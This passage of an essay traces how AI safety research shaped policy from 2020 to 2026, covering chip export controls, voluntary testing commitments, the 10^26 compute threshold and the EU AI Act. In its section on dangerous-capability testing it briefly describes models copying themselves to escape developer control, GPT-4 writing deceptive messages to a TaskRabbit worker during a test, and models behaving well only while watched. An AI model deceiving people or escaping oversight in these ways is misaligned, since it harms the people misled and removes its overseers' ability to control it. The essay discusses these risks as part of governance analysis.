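The rule matches CSET's work more closely on chipmaking machines than on chips. In April 2020 Khan published *Maintaining China's dependence on democracies for advanced computer chips* with Carrick Flynn, who had moved to CSET after writing the 2017 essay on putting research first. As the title suggests, they wanted China to remain unable to make advanced chips, so that it would keep buying foreign ones. The October rule withheld the best chips as well, which gave China a stronger reason to learn to make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that some critics objected for this reason and would have preferred to keep China reliant on suppliers in democracies.

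The contact between CSET and the government is well documented. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner obtained records showing that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. Khan also left CSET to work on technology policy at the National Security Council.

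The Examiner presented the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of CSET's work, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

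The measures have good rival explanations. The Trump administration had already restricted sales to two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, although it licensed sales of some older products for consumer uses. In March 2021, a federal commission on AI and national security recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict advanced chip-making machines. A CNAS report also recommended tighter controls on such machines, coordinated with allies. Three weeks after the announcement, Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, discussed the new rules at a public event, recorded in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

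These sources were not fully independent of CSET. Matheny had been a member of the federal commission, according to his Senate testimony (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*), and CNAS also received grants from Open Philanthropy. Even so, rivalry with China would probably have led to tighter controls without any of them. CSET is more likely to have influenced the details, because officials needed to know which machines only a few firms could make.

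The controls were also not a clear success by the field's own standards. They were meant to limit China's technology, whereas the field worried about catastrophes that could start in any country. In April 2023, six months after research by his own grantees had apparently shaped the controls, Muehlhauser left hardware export controls out of his list of 12 ideas and wrote in a footnote that they had "both pros and cons". He thought they might still help by keeping the supply chain in one piece, so that later safety rules could apply to all of it.

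### Promises to test for dangerous capabilities

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models before release to look for dangers, including the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to share information about risks, encourage outsiders to report flaws, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of this applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4.

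Some of these practices had appeared in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, but the field did not invent them. Armed forces and computer security firms had used red teams for decades, and in May 2023 the White House announced that hackers would be able to attack several companies' models at a conference that summer.

The reference to models that copy themselves is more distinctive. It comes from concern about AI escaping human control, and few people outside the risk-focused field had worked on it. Two months before the commitments, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had listed this ability, which it called self-proliferation, among nine dangerous capabilities, such as deception and acquiring weapons. A model with this ability might break out of its developer's computers, earn money, rent computing power and run more copies of itself.

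Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers ask whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it has a tendency to do so. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that a criminal used it or that the model itself had bad aims. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run, test again during the run, and use the results to decide whether to continue, whether to release the model and how to protect it.

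Much of this drew on older research. The proposal that governments track AI capabilities came from Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper, and Shevlane's own work on structured access provided a way for outsiders to test a model. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 test, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs.

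The newer part was the plan for connecting test results to decisions about training and release. It took shape at a discussion and a one-day workshop in February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but before that of GPT-4. So the paper was partly a response to events, but its authors could write it quickly because they had been working for years on the ideas it drew on.

The ideas probably reached the White House through the companies. The paper's 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three companies joined the commitments. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had moved to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had helped set up GovAI, had moved to OpenAI. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, had co-founded Anthropic. An official who asked these companies what they could promise would have heard the field's ideas without reading any of its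 papers. Companies also had an obvious reason to suggest tests that some of them were already running, since those promises would require little extra work or money.

The tests were far from ready. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that very few existing evaluations were aimed at extreme risks, and that there were too few outside auditors. They expected tests of a model's tendencies to be the hardest to build, partly because a model that can detect a test might behave well only while being tested. A year later, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared American, European and Chinese policies with the available technology. It concluded that nobody knew how to carry out the required evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and cited a review that found no tests for many risks. In this area, the field's problem in 2023 was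 a shortage of technical research, which more lobbying would not have fixed.

### How 10^26 got into the executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their training plans, the steps they took to prevent theft of the model, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, for its legal authority.

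One A100, a chip then in wide use for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Ten thousand of them running at full speed would therefore take about a year to reach the threshold.

Computing power is attractive to regulate because large clusters of chips need buildings, electricity and products from a handful of suppliers, whereas data and software are easy to copy and hard to trace. A developer also knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Heim and Koessler recommend using this number only to decide which models deserve a closer look, because it doesn't measure danger directly.

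The idea of governing AI through computing power was several years old by 2023. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out, in 2018, how much computing power mattered for governance. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called for a company to measure the computing power behind one project in detail, so that outsiders could check claims about it. Other researchers collected figures on past models and found that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. This research supplied the unit of measurement and showed how much computing power existing models had used, but it didn't supply a threshold.

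By April 2023, Muehlhauser had suggested export controls on models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. He expressed the threshold in money, giving the example of "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today".

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought regulating frontier models would require safety standards, a way for government to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The second requirement included registration and reporting, a version of which the executive order later required.

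Their paper also combined older research with new work. They took the definition of a foundation model, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, from an earlier report, and relied on existing studies of how models improve with scale. Seven of the 24 authors had also worked on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The new part was a regulatory scheme for a single class of powerful models, based on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread beyond anyone's control.

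Anderljung and colleagues said that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, and they left open which agency should be in charge. In an appendix they considered several ways to draw the line but made no definite recommendation. The November 2023 revision gives 10^26 operations as an example and estimates that this much computing would cost around $100 million. At that price, Muehlhauser's billion dollars would have bought about ten times as much. Because the revision came out after the executive order, it cannot show that the number originated in the paper.

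Anderljung and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Two of them, Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, had commented on the draft of Flynn's 2017 essay, which recommended holding back because of such uncertainty.

The number appeared in public testimony six weeks before the order. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Alstott had worked on technology at the White House before joining RAND, as had RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny.

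| Date | Source | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Muehlhauser's list | Computing worth $1 billion, as an example |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Models more powerful than the best then available |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott | More than 10^26 operations |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data |
| November 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, revised text | 10^26 operations, as an example |

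Besides testifying, RAND contributed to Biden's order, though RAND and its critics disagreed about how much. The fullest account comes from a hostile letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, in which the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, accused the administration of using AI rules to control speech. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. A RAND spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duty.

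Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered much of the same ground, but its requirements were weaker.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Report clusters that could train powerful models, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips | Report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second |
| Check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Have cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models |
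| Require developers to keep powerful models secure | Require developers to report how they keep them secure |
| Require an independent assessment, which could delay an unsafe model | Require developers to report the results of their safety tests |

The threshold for clusters differs the most. At the speed Heim and Koessler give, a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to perform 10^20 operations a second, making it 32 times the size of Alstott's example. It would still need about 100,000 of the newer H100 chips. Somebody in government evidently changed the figures or got them from elsewhere.

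The shared figure of 10^26 also does not prove that the government took it from RAND. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the threshold arbitrary, gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. Anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model would have chosen 10^26, just as the EU, which wanted to include some existing models, chose 10^25. RAND was helping with the order, so Alstott may even have been repeating a figure already in the government's draft.

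Officials also had older precedents to work from. American export law had restricted computers by their speed since the Cold War, and the chip controls of 2022 defined advanced chips by their performance. Sastry and colleagues add that several researchers had suggested checks on the customers of cloud companies, to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips they could no longer buy. This part of the order therefore continued the export policy of the year before.

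Company lobbying explains less of the reporting duty. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing requirement, which the order did not create. But companies had little reason to object to a threshold that exempted every model they had released, and the order mainly required developers of models above it to provide information.

Early research had done only part of the work behind the reporting duty. Hwang and the people who charted training runs had provided a way to measure models, but when Heim and Koessler reviewed the literature on thresholds in 2024, they found little, and every paper they listed as proposing one dated from 2023 or later. Sastry and colleagues published their long case for regulating computing power more than three months after Biden had signed the order. People turned an old idea into a usable rule within a few months of GPT-4's release, and they might have done so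 in 2021 with less time pressure.

Some of the drafting happened in private. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, describes an email that Alstott sent on 19 April to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. The email included a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the proposal was not yet final.

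Earlier that week, Muehlhauser had noted that experts had begun to draft details for most of his ideas. At least one person had evidently made a lot of progress on licensing, so the field was better prepared that spring than the public record suggests. But Alstott came to the work from government, and his proposal does not show that anyone had a design ready before ChatGPT. It was also little help to the aides who met Akash Wasil in the following weeks and asked whether he had draft legislation.

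### Britain's taskforce and institute

The British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, partly to build up Britain's own abilities in AI. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's head. Hogarth was an investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race towards "God-like AI". By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on safety. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, several companies agreed to let governments help test their next models before release, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

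The institute's job closely resembles the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. Shevlane and colleagues cited and repeated that proposal in their advice to policymakers in May 2023. The taskforce's new name also included the word "frontier", which both 2023 papers used. But British officials could have picked up the word from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had founded a Frontier Model Forum in July.

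Several people connect the papers to the institute. Jade Leung co-wrote both papers and had co-organised the February workshop on dangerous capabilities. She joined the taskforce from OpenAI that autumn and later became the institute's chief technology officer. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. GovAI lent staff to the technology ministry.

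Leung is a good example of how the field's early work proved useful. In 2017 she asked where policy research was supposed to be used. In 2023 she was helping a government build a laboratory to run tests she had helped propose.

Politics explains much of the rest. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety after Brexit, and Google DeepMind was based in London. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street, two weeks before he announced the summit. He might well have held a summit without GovAI. It is harder to see how he could have staffed a testing institute so quickly without its help, because few people outside the companies knew how to look for dangerous capabilities.

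Politico wrote that researchers connected with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it made the claim in one sentence and named none of them. The appointments support only the milder claim that such people were unusually well represented, because Hogarth was an investor and the advisory board also included officials from the security services.

### Fellows in Congress

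Politico's article, which was mainly about Washington, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

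Among the critics, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that focusing on existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms such as bias, and that licences would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funders had an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board.

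Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen people for their views on long-term risk or assign them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for frontier models would impose costs on the largest companies and so help smaller ones.

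Politico found a document from August 2022 that weakens the defence a little. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's report as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That was an exaggeration, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman, made the fairer complaint that paying through Horizon made the original source of the money harder to see.

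The practice was not new. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) had described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that groups such as TechCongress also sponsored congressional fellows. Both sides agreed that outside money had so much influence partly because the government employed too few people who understood AI.

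We know little about what the fellows changed. The biosecurity fellow in Senator Todd Young's office did little work on AI policy, according to his spokesperson, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had mostly worked on chips and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. It is also unclear whether RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy, worth more than $15 million in 2023, affected its recommendations. RAND said they did not, but *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview about a later Politico investigation, reports that some RAND employees were worried about the relationship with Open Philanthropy.

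The placements do show that the field had carried out part of Flynn's plan, getting people into useful positions before the time came to act. Some of those people had settled on a policy by 2023, but not all on the same one. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress that year, while Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

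## How groups that campaigned early fared

Some of those who worried about catastrophic risk campaigned before 2023. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was asking European lawmakers to adopt its own draft legal text on general-purpose AI. Other groups had campaigned for longer against discrimination by algorithms and autonomous weapons. If these groups were better prepared in 2023 than the researchers, or got more of what they wanted, that would count against the advice to put research before advocacy.

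### A gap in the European draft

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, set strict conditions for high-risk ones, such as hiring and law enforcement, and left most others alone. A model that could both write poems and screen job applicants had no obvious place among these categories. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes of talks between national governments which record that the Commission had seen no need to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The report was written for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

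The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the draft EU AI Act appeared. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, reported that the office had three staff, including Mark Brakel, a former diplomat. The institute's *EU AI Act* page lists a position paper from August 2021.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) contains four draft articles and a short case for them. It argues that the Commission's scheme put the whole burden on companies using a model rather than on the company that made it. A small firm building a recruitment tool on an American language model might have to prove things about the model that only its developer knew. The paper's examples of harm include anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. The paper doesn't mention extinction. The institute found a way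 to talk to European officials about AI risk that suited their existing concerns, while many people in the field thought that raising the subject with officials would make them look crazy.

### An exemption, some duties, then a delay

The first change to the draft went against FLI. National governments negotiate in the Council, which a different country chairs every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian chair proposed an article under which the law would not cover a general-purpose system just because it was sold. Only whoever put the system to a use the law covered would have duties.

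People in the field disagreed about whether this was bad. In the EA Forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, the person who posted the news called the article a double-edged sword because it exempted the systems that most needed checking but also created a legal category to which lawmakers could later attach duties. Another commenter leaned in favour of the exemption, because rules designed for high-risk products would suit general-purpose AI badly and no regulation seemed better than the wrong kind. A third thought the change fairly reasonable but wanted developers to watch for customers who put their systems to unregistered high-risk uses. Flynn had described this sign uncertainty in 2017, and it remained even when people had a specific text to read.

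In its draft articles, FLI copied the Slovenian definition of the new category almost word for word, including the examples of image recognition and translation, but reversed its effect by imposing duties on every developer of such a system.

France, which held the chair in the first half of 2022, also proposed duties for developers, though it would have let companies check their own compliance. FLI's influence on this proposal is hard to judge. FLI's own paper reports that the French were already reconsidering the Slovenian article, and that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested covering general-purpose systems before then. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner, however, praised FLI's staff as pragmatic, with "legal and technical expertise".

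Companies resisted rules for general-purpose systems. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that several of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for these systems to meet, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. In September the American government sent the Czech chair a paper with similar objections. Schyns found that by January 2023 members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28. FLI was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine recorded meetings, although many members did not have to report theirs.

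Late in 2022 Politico described FLI as winning against Google and Microsoft. Then, on 6 December, the Council adopted a position that applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details at least a year and a half later. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations, notes that a developer could have avoided even these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Schyns called the delay a win for the companies. They had kept most of the substantive requirements out of the law, although FLI and its allies had got general-purpose systems included.

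### After ChatGPT

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council's vote. The Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, so it could still react. Its members had filed competing amendments on general-purpose AI in 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, while the parties further right wanted lighter duties or none. Unlike Congress, the Parliament therefore had several legal texts to choose from when the subject became urgent.

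The Parliament's lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The milder version adopted in June created a separate category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with help from independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the retreat to lobbying, with 67 recorded meetings in March alone. Some members also objected that the first proposal would have covered many harmless activities.

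Both sides went into the final talks with detailed proposals. The Future of Life Institute (2023) made recommendations on outside assessments, loopholes and a European AI Office. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the think tank The Future Society, proposed several tiers of rules and set out what each tier would require and how to enforce it. It drew on two years of research, so the group had been doing research and following the legislation at the same time. Meta gave governments a 134-page document in the same four-column layout as the negotiators' working paper, with Meta's wording where the final compromise would go.

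Companies also had far better access to senior Commission officials, who held 84 meetings about AI with industry in 2023 and 12 with civil society. The head of CeSIA later quoted this seven-to-one ratio.

In November, France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the rules on foundation models. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they wanted the law to focus on uses, with a code of conduct for the models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, blamed pressure from two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in a public statement, *Protect the EU AI Act*, that exempting the models could turn the Act into "a paper tiger". The Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Negotiators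 reached a deal on 8 December.

### How much of the deal was FLI's

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), written two days before the deal, can be compared with FLI's draft from 19 months earlier.

| | FLI's draft, May 2022 | Commission's compromise, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has safety duties | Developers of all general-purpose systems | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
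| Checks before release | An outside body assesses the system | The developer evaluates and attacks its own model |
| Risks to consider | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Systemic risks, including major accidents |
| Information for customers | Instructions and safety information | Documentation on capabilities and limits |
| Official record | Entry in an EU database | Notice to the Commission, which publishes a list |

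FLI got its main demand, legal duties for developers themselves. Microsoft had argued in 2022 against including any section on such duties. FLI did not get the outside assessment, the strictest part of its draft.

The threshold did not come from FLI's paper, which charted the computing power behind well-known systems but did not propose a limit. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the idea of a threshold entered the talks late, and negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The analysis credits a "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, with suggesting regulation by computing power, but the work it cites is a study of trends in training, so this is weak evidence of GovAI's role. In October, Google (2023) argued unsuccessfully that any extra tier should depend on a model's tested performance.

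The compromise also lists the risks the field cared about most, including loss of control, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. It attributes the list to "international approaches", and the wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 published in October 2023. FLI's 2022 articles contained nothing like this list.

The field also had allies in demanding that the EU AI Act cover general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru and other researchers known for work on discrimination and other present harms published a brief against exempting it, with more than 50 supporters, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Given their support and the shock of ChatGPT, the Parliament would probably have covered these models without FLI. FLI is more likely to have mattered in 2022, when it had a text ready and few voters had heard of the subject.

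One clear benefit of waiting was that by late 2023 negotiators could reserve the heavier duties for the largest models. FLI's list of influential general-purpose systems included BERT, a language model that Google had released for free in 2018 and trained with a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. FLI's draft would have required an outside assessment for a system like that. If the Council had adopted the draft in 2022, the EU might have burdened many small, fairly harmless models.

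But leaving the details until 2023 also caused problems. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed some of its faults on the "enormous time pressure" that followed ChatGPT, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. That essay, which is hostile to the Act, mentions FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as part of the alarm in that period, so FLI may have added to the pressure. Mazzini's complaint still suggests that more drafting in 2021 and 2022 would have helped, even if lawmakers had later narrowed the result.

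### American bills on discrimination and privacy

In the United States, most of the people who had legal text before ChatGPT were concerned with discrimination, privacy and consumer harm. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, named the Federal Trade Commission as the regulator, specified which companies it covered and had sponsors in both chambers. It was close to the fourth level of readiness, well ahead of anything the risk-focused field had written for Congress.

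It had still not passed by autumn 2023, when Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, listed the bills before Congress. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) lists seven reintroduced bills on new agencies, risk assessment and transparency. Six had no major changes related to generative AI, and the seventh had a slightly wider definition. One of the seven would have created a commission to oversee digital platforms, and another dealt with the readability of terms of service.

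ChatGPT had therefore given these bills' sponsors an opening, but their existing bills did not fully cover models like it. Lenhart found that none of the risk and transparency bills from the previous Congress had specific rules on disclosing training data or on attacking general-purpose models to find their flaws. That Congress's bills on researchers' access to data all focused on social media. A bill written in 2019 about automated decisions could still cover a chatbot that screened job applicants, but it would not include instructions for testing GPT-4.

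Newcomers caught up quickly. By October 2023 Senators Markey and Budd had introduced a bill on whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for licensing models like GPT-4. The framework got plenty of attention, though it was not a bill. Lenhart thought the main change in 2023 was that "existential risks" entered a debate that had previously been about present harms. The earlier campaigners lost their central place in that debate despite four years of drafting.

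Congress had passed only modest AI legislation. Lenhart mentions the Advancing American AI Act, which was attached to the defence act for 2023 and mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. She notes that provisions for task forces and reports usually pass in such packages. Bills that imposed requirements on private companies had no similarly easy way to pass.

Campaigners got more from the White House, though what they got had no legal force. In October 2022 its science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the option of a human alternative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, helped write it while working there, much as people from CSET had helped with the chip controls. Biden's executive order of October 2023 cited the Blueprint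 in its policy on civil rights. Personal contact and years of research seem to have mattered more here than the text of any bill.

Groups that campaigned early also did better outside Washington. San Francisco stopped its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring software for bias. A city council is easier to persuade than Congress, and both laws dealt with a single use that voters could easily picture.

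### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 to seek a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Flynn questioned the value of this and other campaigns in the 2017 essay.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. The campaign against these weapons started with a named idea, had a very large coalition, and by 2019 had an outline of what a treaty should contain. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of these weapons, and only four voted against. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few military powers could hold up the rest in Geneva.

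In November 2023 the governments in Geneva asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The governments did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. In November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing rules. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

The campaign has not yet produced a treaty, which is discouraging for advocates. But this also means it has not locked in a bad treaty, which is the usual fear about advocacy. More research would probably not have brought a treaty much sooner, since the main obstacle was that powerful states wanted to keep their options open. If governments eventually adopt binding rules, the campaign's long presence in Geneva may prove quite valuable.

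### Two prepared proposals outside AI

The report on Soviet nuclear weapons that Ash Carter brought to the Senate in November 1991 is an example of well-timed research. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and was falling apart. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for the task force behind the report, and Carnegie's president arranged his meeting with Senators Nunn and Lugar. By 2013, according to Muehlhauser, the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

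Nunn said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But it was not the only reason for the law, because the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The research gave willing politicians evidence and details, and a foundation president helped its authors reach them. Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that governing a technology can do a lot of good, and does not suggest that AI poses a similar problem.

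The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a more recent example. Congress set it up in 2018 to recommend a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks, and it published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies through software from a company called SolarWinds. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* argues that a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks drew heavily on the commission's work. It also says that about 80% of the commission's recommendations were implemented over five years.

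The essay does not define "implemented", so the figure may include measures still in progress, which would make it much less impressive than a count of finished ones. The figure is also weak evidence about preparing for a crisis, because some of the recommendations were adopted without one. Congress voted to create a National Cyber Director, one of the commission's main proposals, days before the SolarWinds hack became public.

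The commission also had an advantage that no outside group could copy. A senator and a member of the House chaired it, so its own members could introduce the legislation it drafted. According to the same essay, the laws in its examples came from relationships inside government. One example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, using existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. Many people regard those powers as a mistake, so having text ready can also speed up a bad law.

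### What the successful cases had in common

The level of readiness does not predict the results very well.

| Case | Level when the chance came | Years of campaigning | Result | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI on general-purpose AI | 3, as amendments | About 2½ | Legal duties for developers, without outside assessment | Text, and a law already on its way |
| American bills on AI harms | Close to 4 | At least 4 | No federal law on companies, but a non-binding Blueprint | Research and contacts at the White House |
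| Autonomous weapons | 1, later 2 | 13 | No treaty, but a decision to start developing rules | A large coalition, held back by consensus |
| Carter's report | 2 | Less than 1 | A law within weeks | Research, and a meeting with willing senators |
| Solarium Commission | 3 to 4 | About 2, to the 2022 law | A reporting law and a National Cyber Director | Text, and members in Congress |

Carter succeeded within weeks without a bill, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act had sponsors and made no progress. Whether opponents could win by doing nothing mattered more than having a bill. They could in Geneva, and usually could in Congress. But the EU was going to pass some kind of AI law, so companies had to argue about its contents, and a group of three people with good amendments could affect the result. The defence bill that Congress passes every year gave the Solarium Commission a similar opportunity.

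Five cases cannot prove this, and they were not a fair sample. Carter's report and the Solarium Commission are well known because they worked, and nobody seems to have counted the reports that reached senators in other crises and changed nothing. The opposition also differed, because no large industry stood to lose money if Russian warheads were dismantled, while Google and Microsoft were defending products they hoped to sell widely.

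The comparison suggests that an earlier start by the risk-focused field would most likely have helped in Brussels, where a law was already in progress and FLI's small team had little help with its wording from the field's research institutes. It might also have helped at the White House, since an executive order needs no vote and officials were accepting drafts from outsiders. A finished licensing bill would have helped less in Congress, where it would have faced the same obstacles as the Algorithmic Accountability Act and opposition from larger companies.

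## What became of the 2023 proposals by the end of 2026

Since 2023, governments have adopted, weakened or rejected many of the ideas discussed that year. This is some evidence about whether the ideas were good, although nobody can observe what a licensing law passed in 2023 would have done. If the ideas soon looked mistaken, the people who urged caution were right to fear locking them in. Ideas that held up but came too late or with too little detail would support the claim that AI governance was unready.

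### Orders, vetoes and state laws

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department never finished its proposed rule requiring developers of the largest models to report every quarter. Flynn's case for waiting assumed that governments find it hard to undo a policy, but Trump undid this one with a signature. The AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

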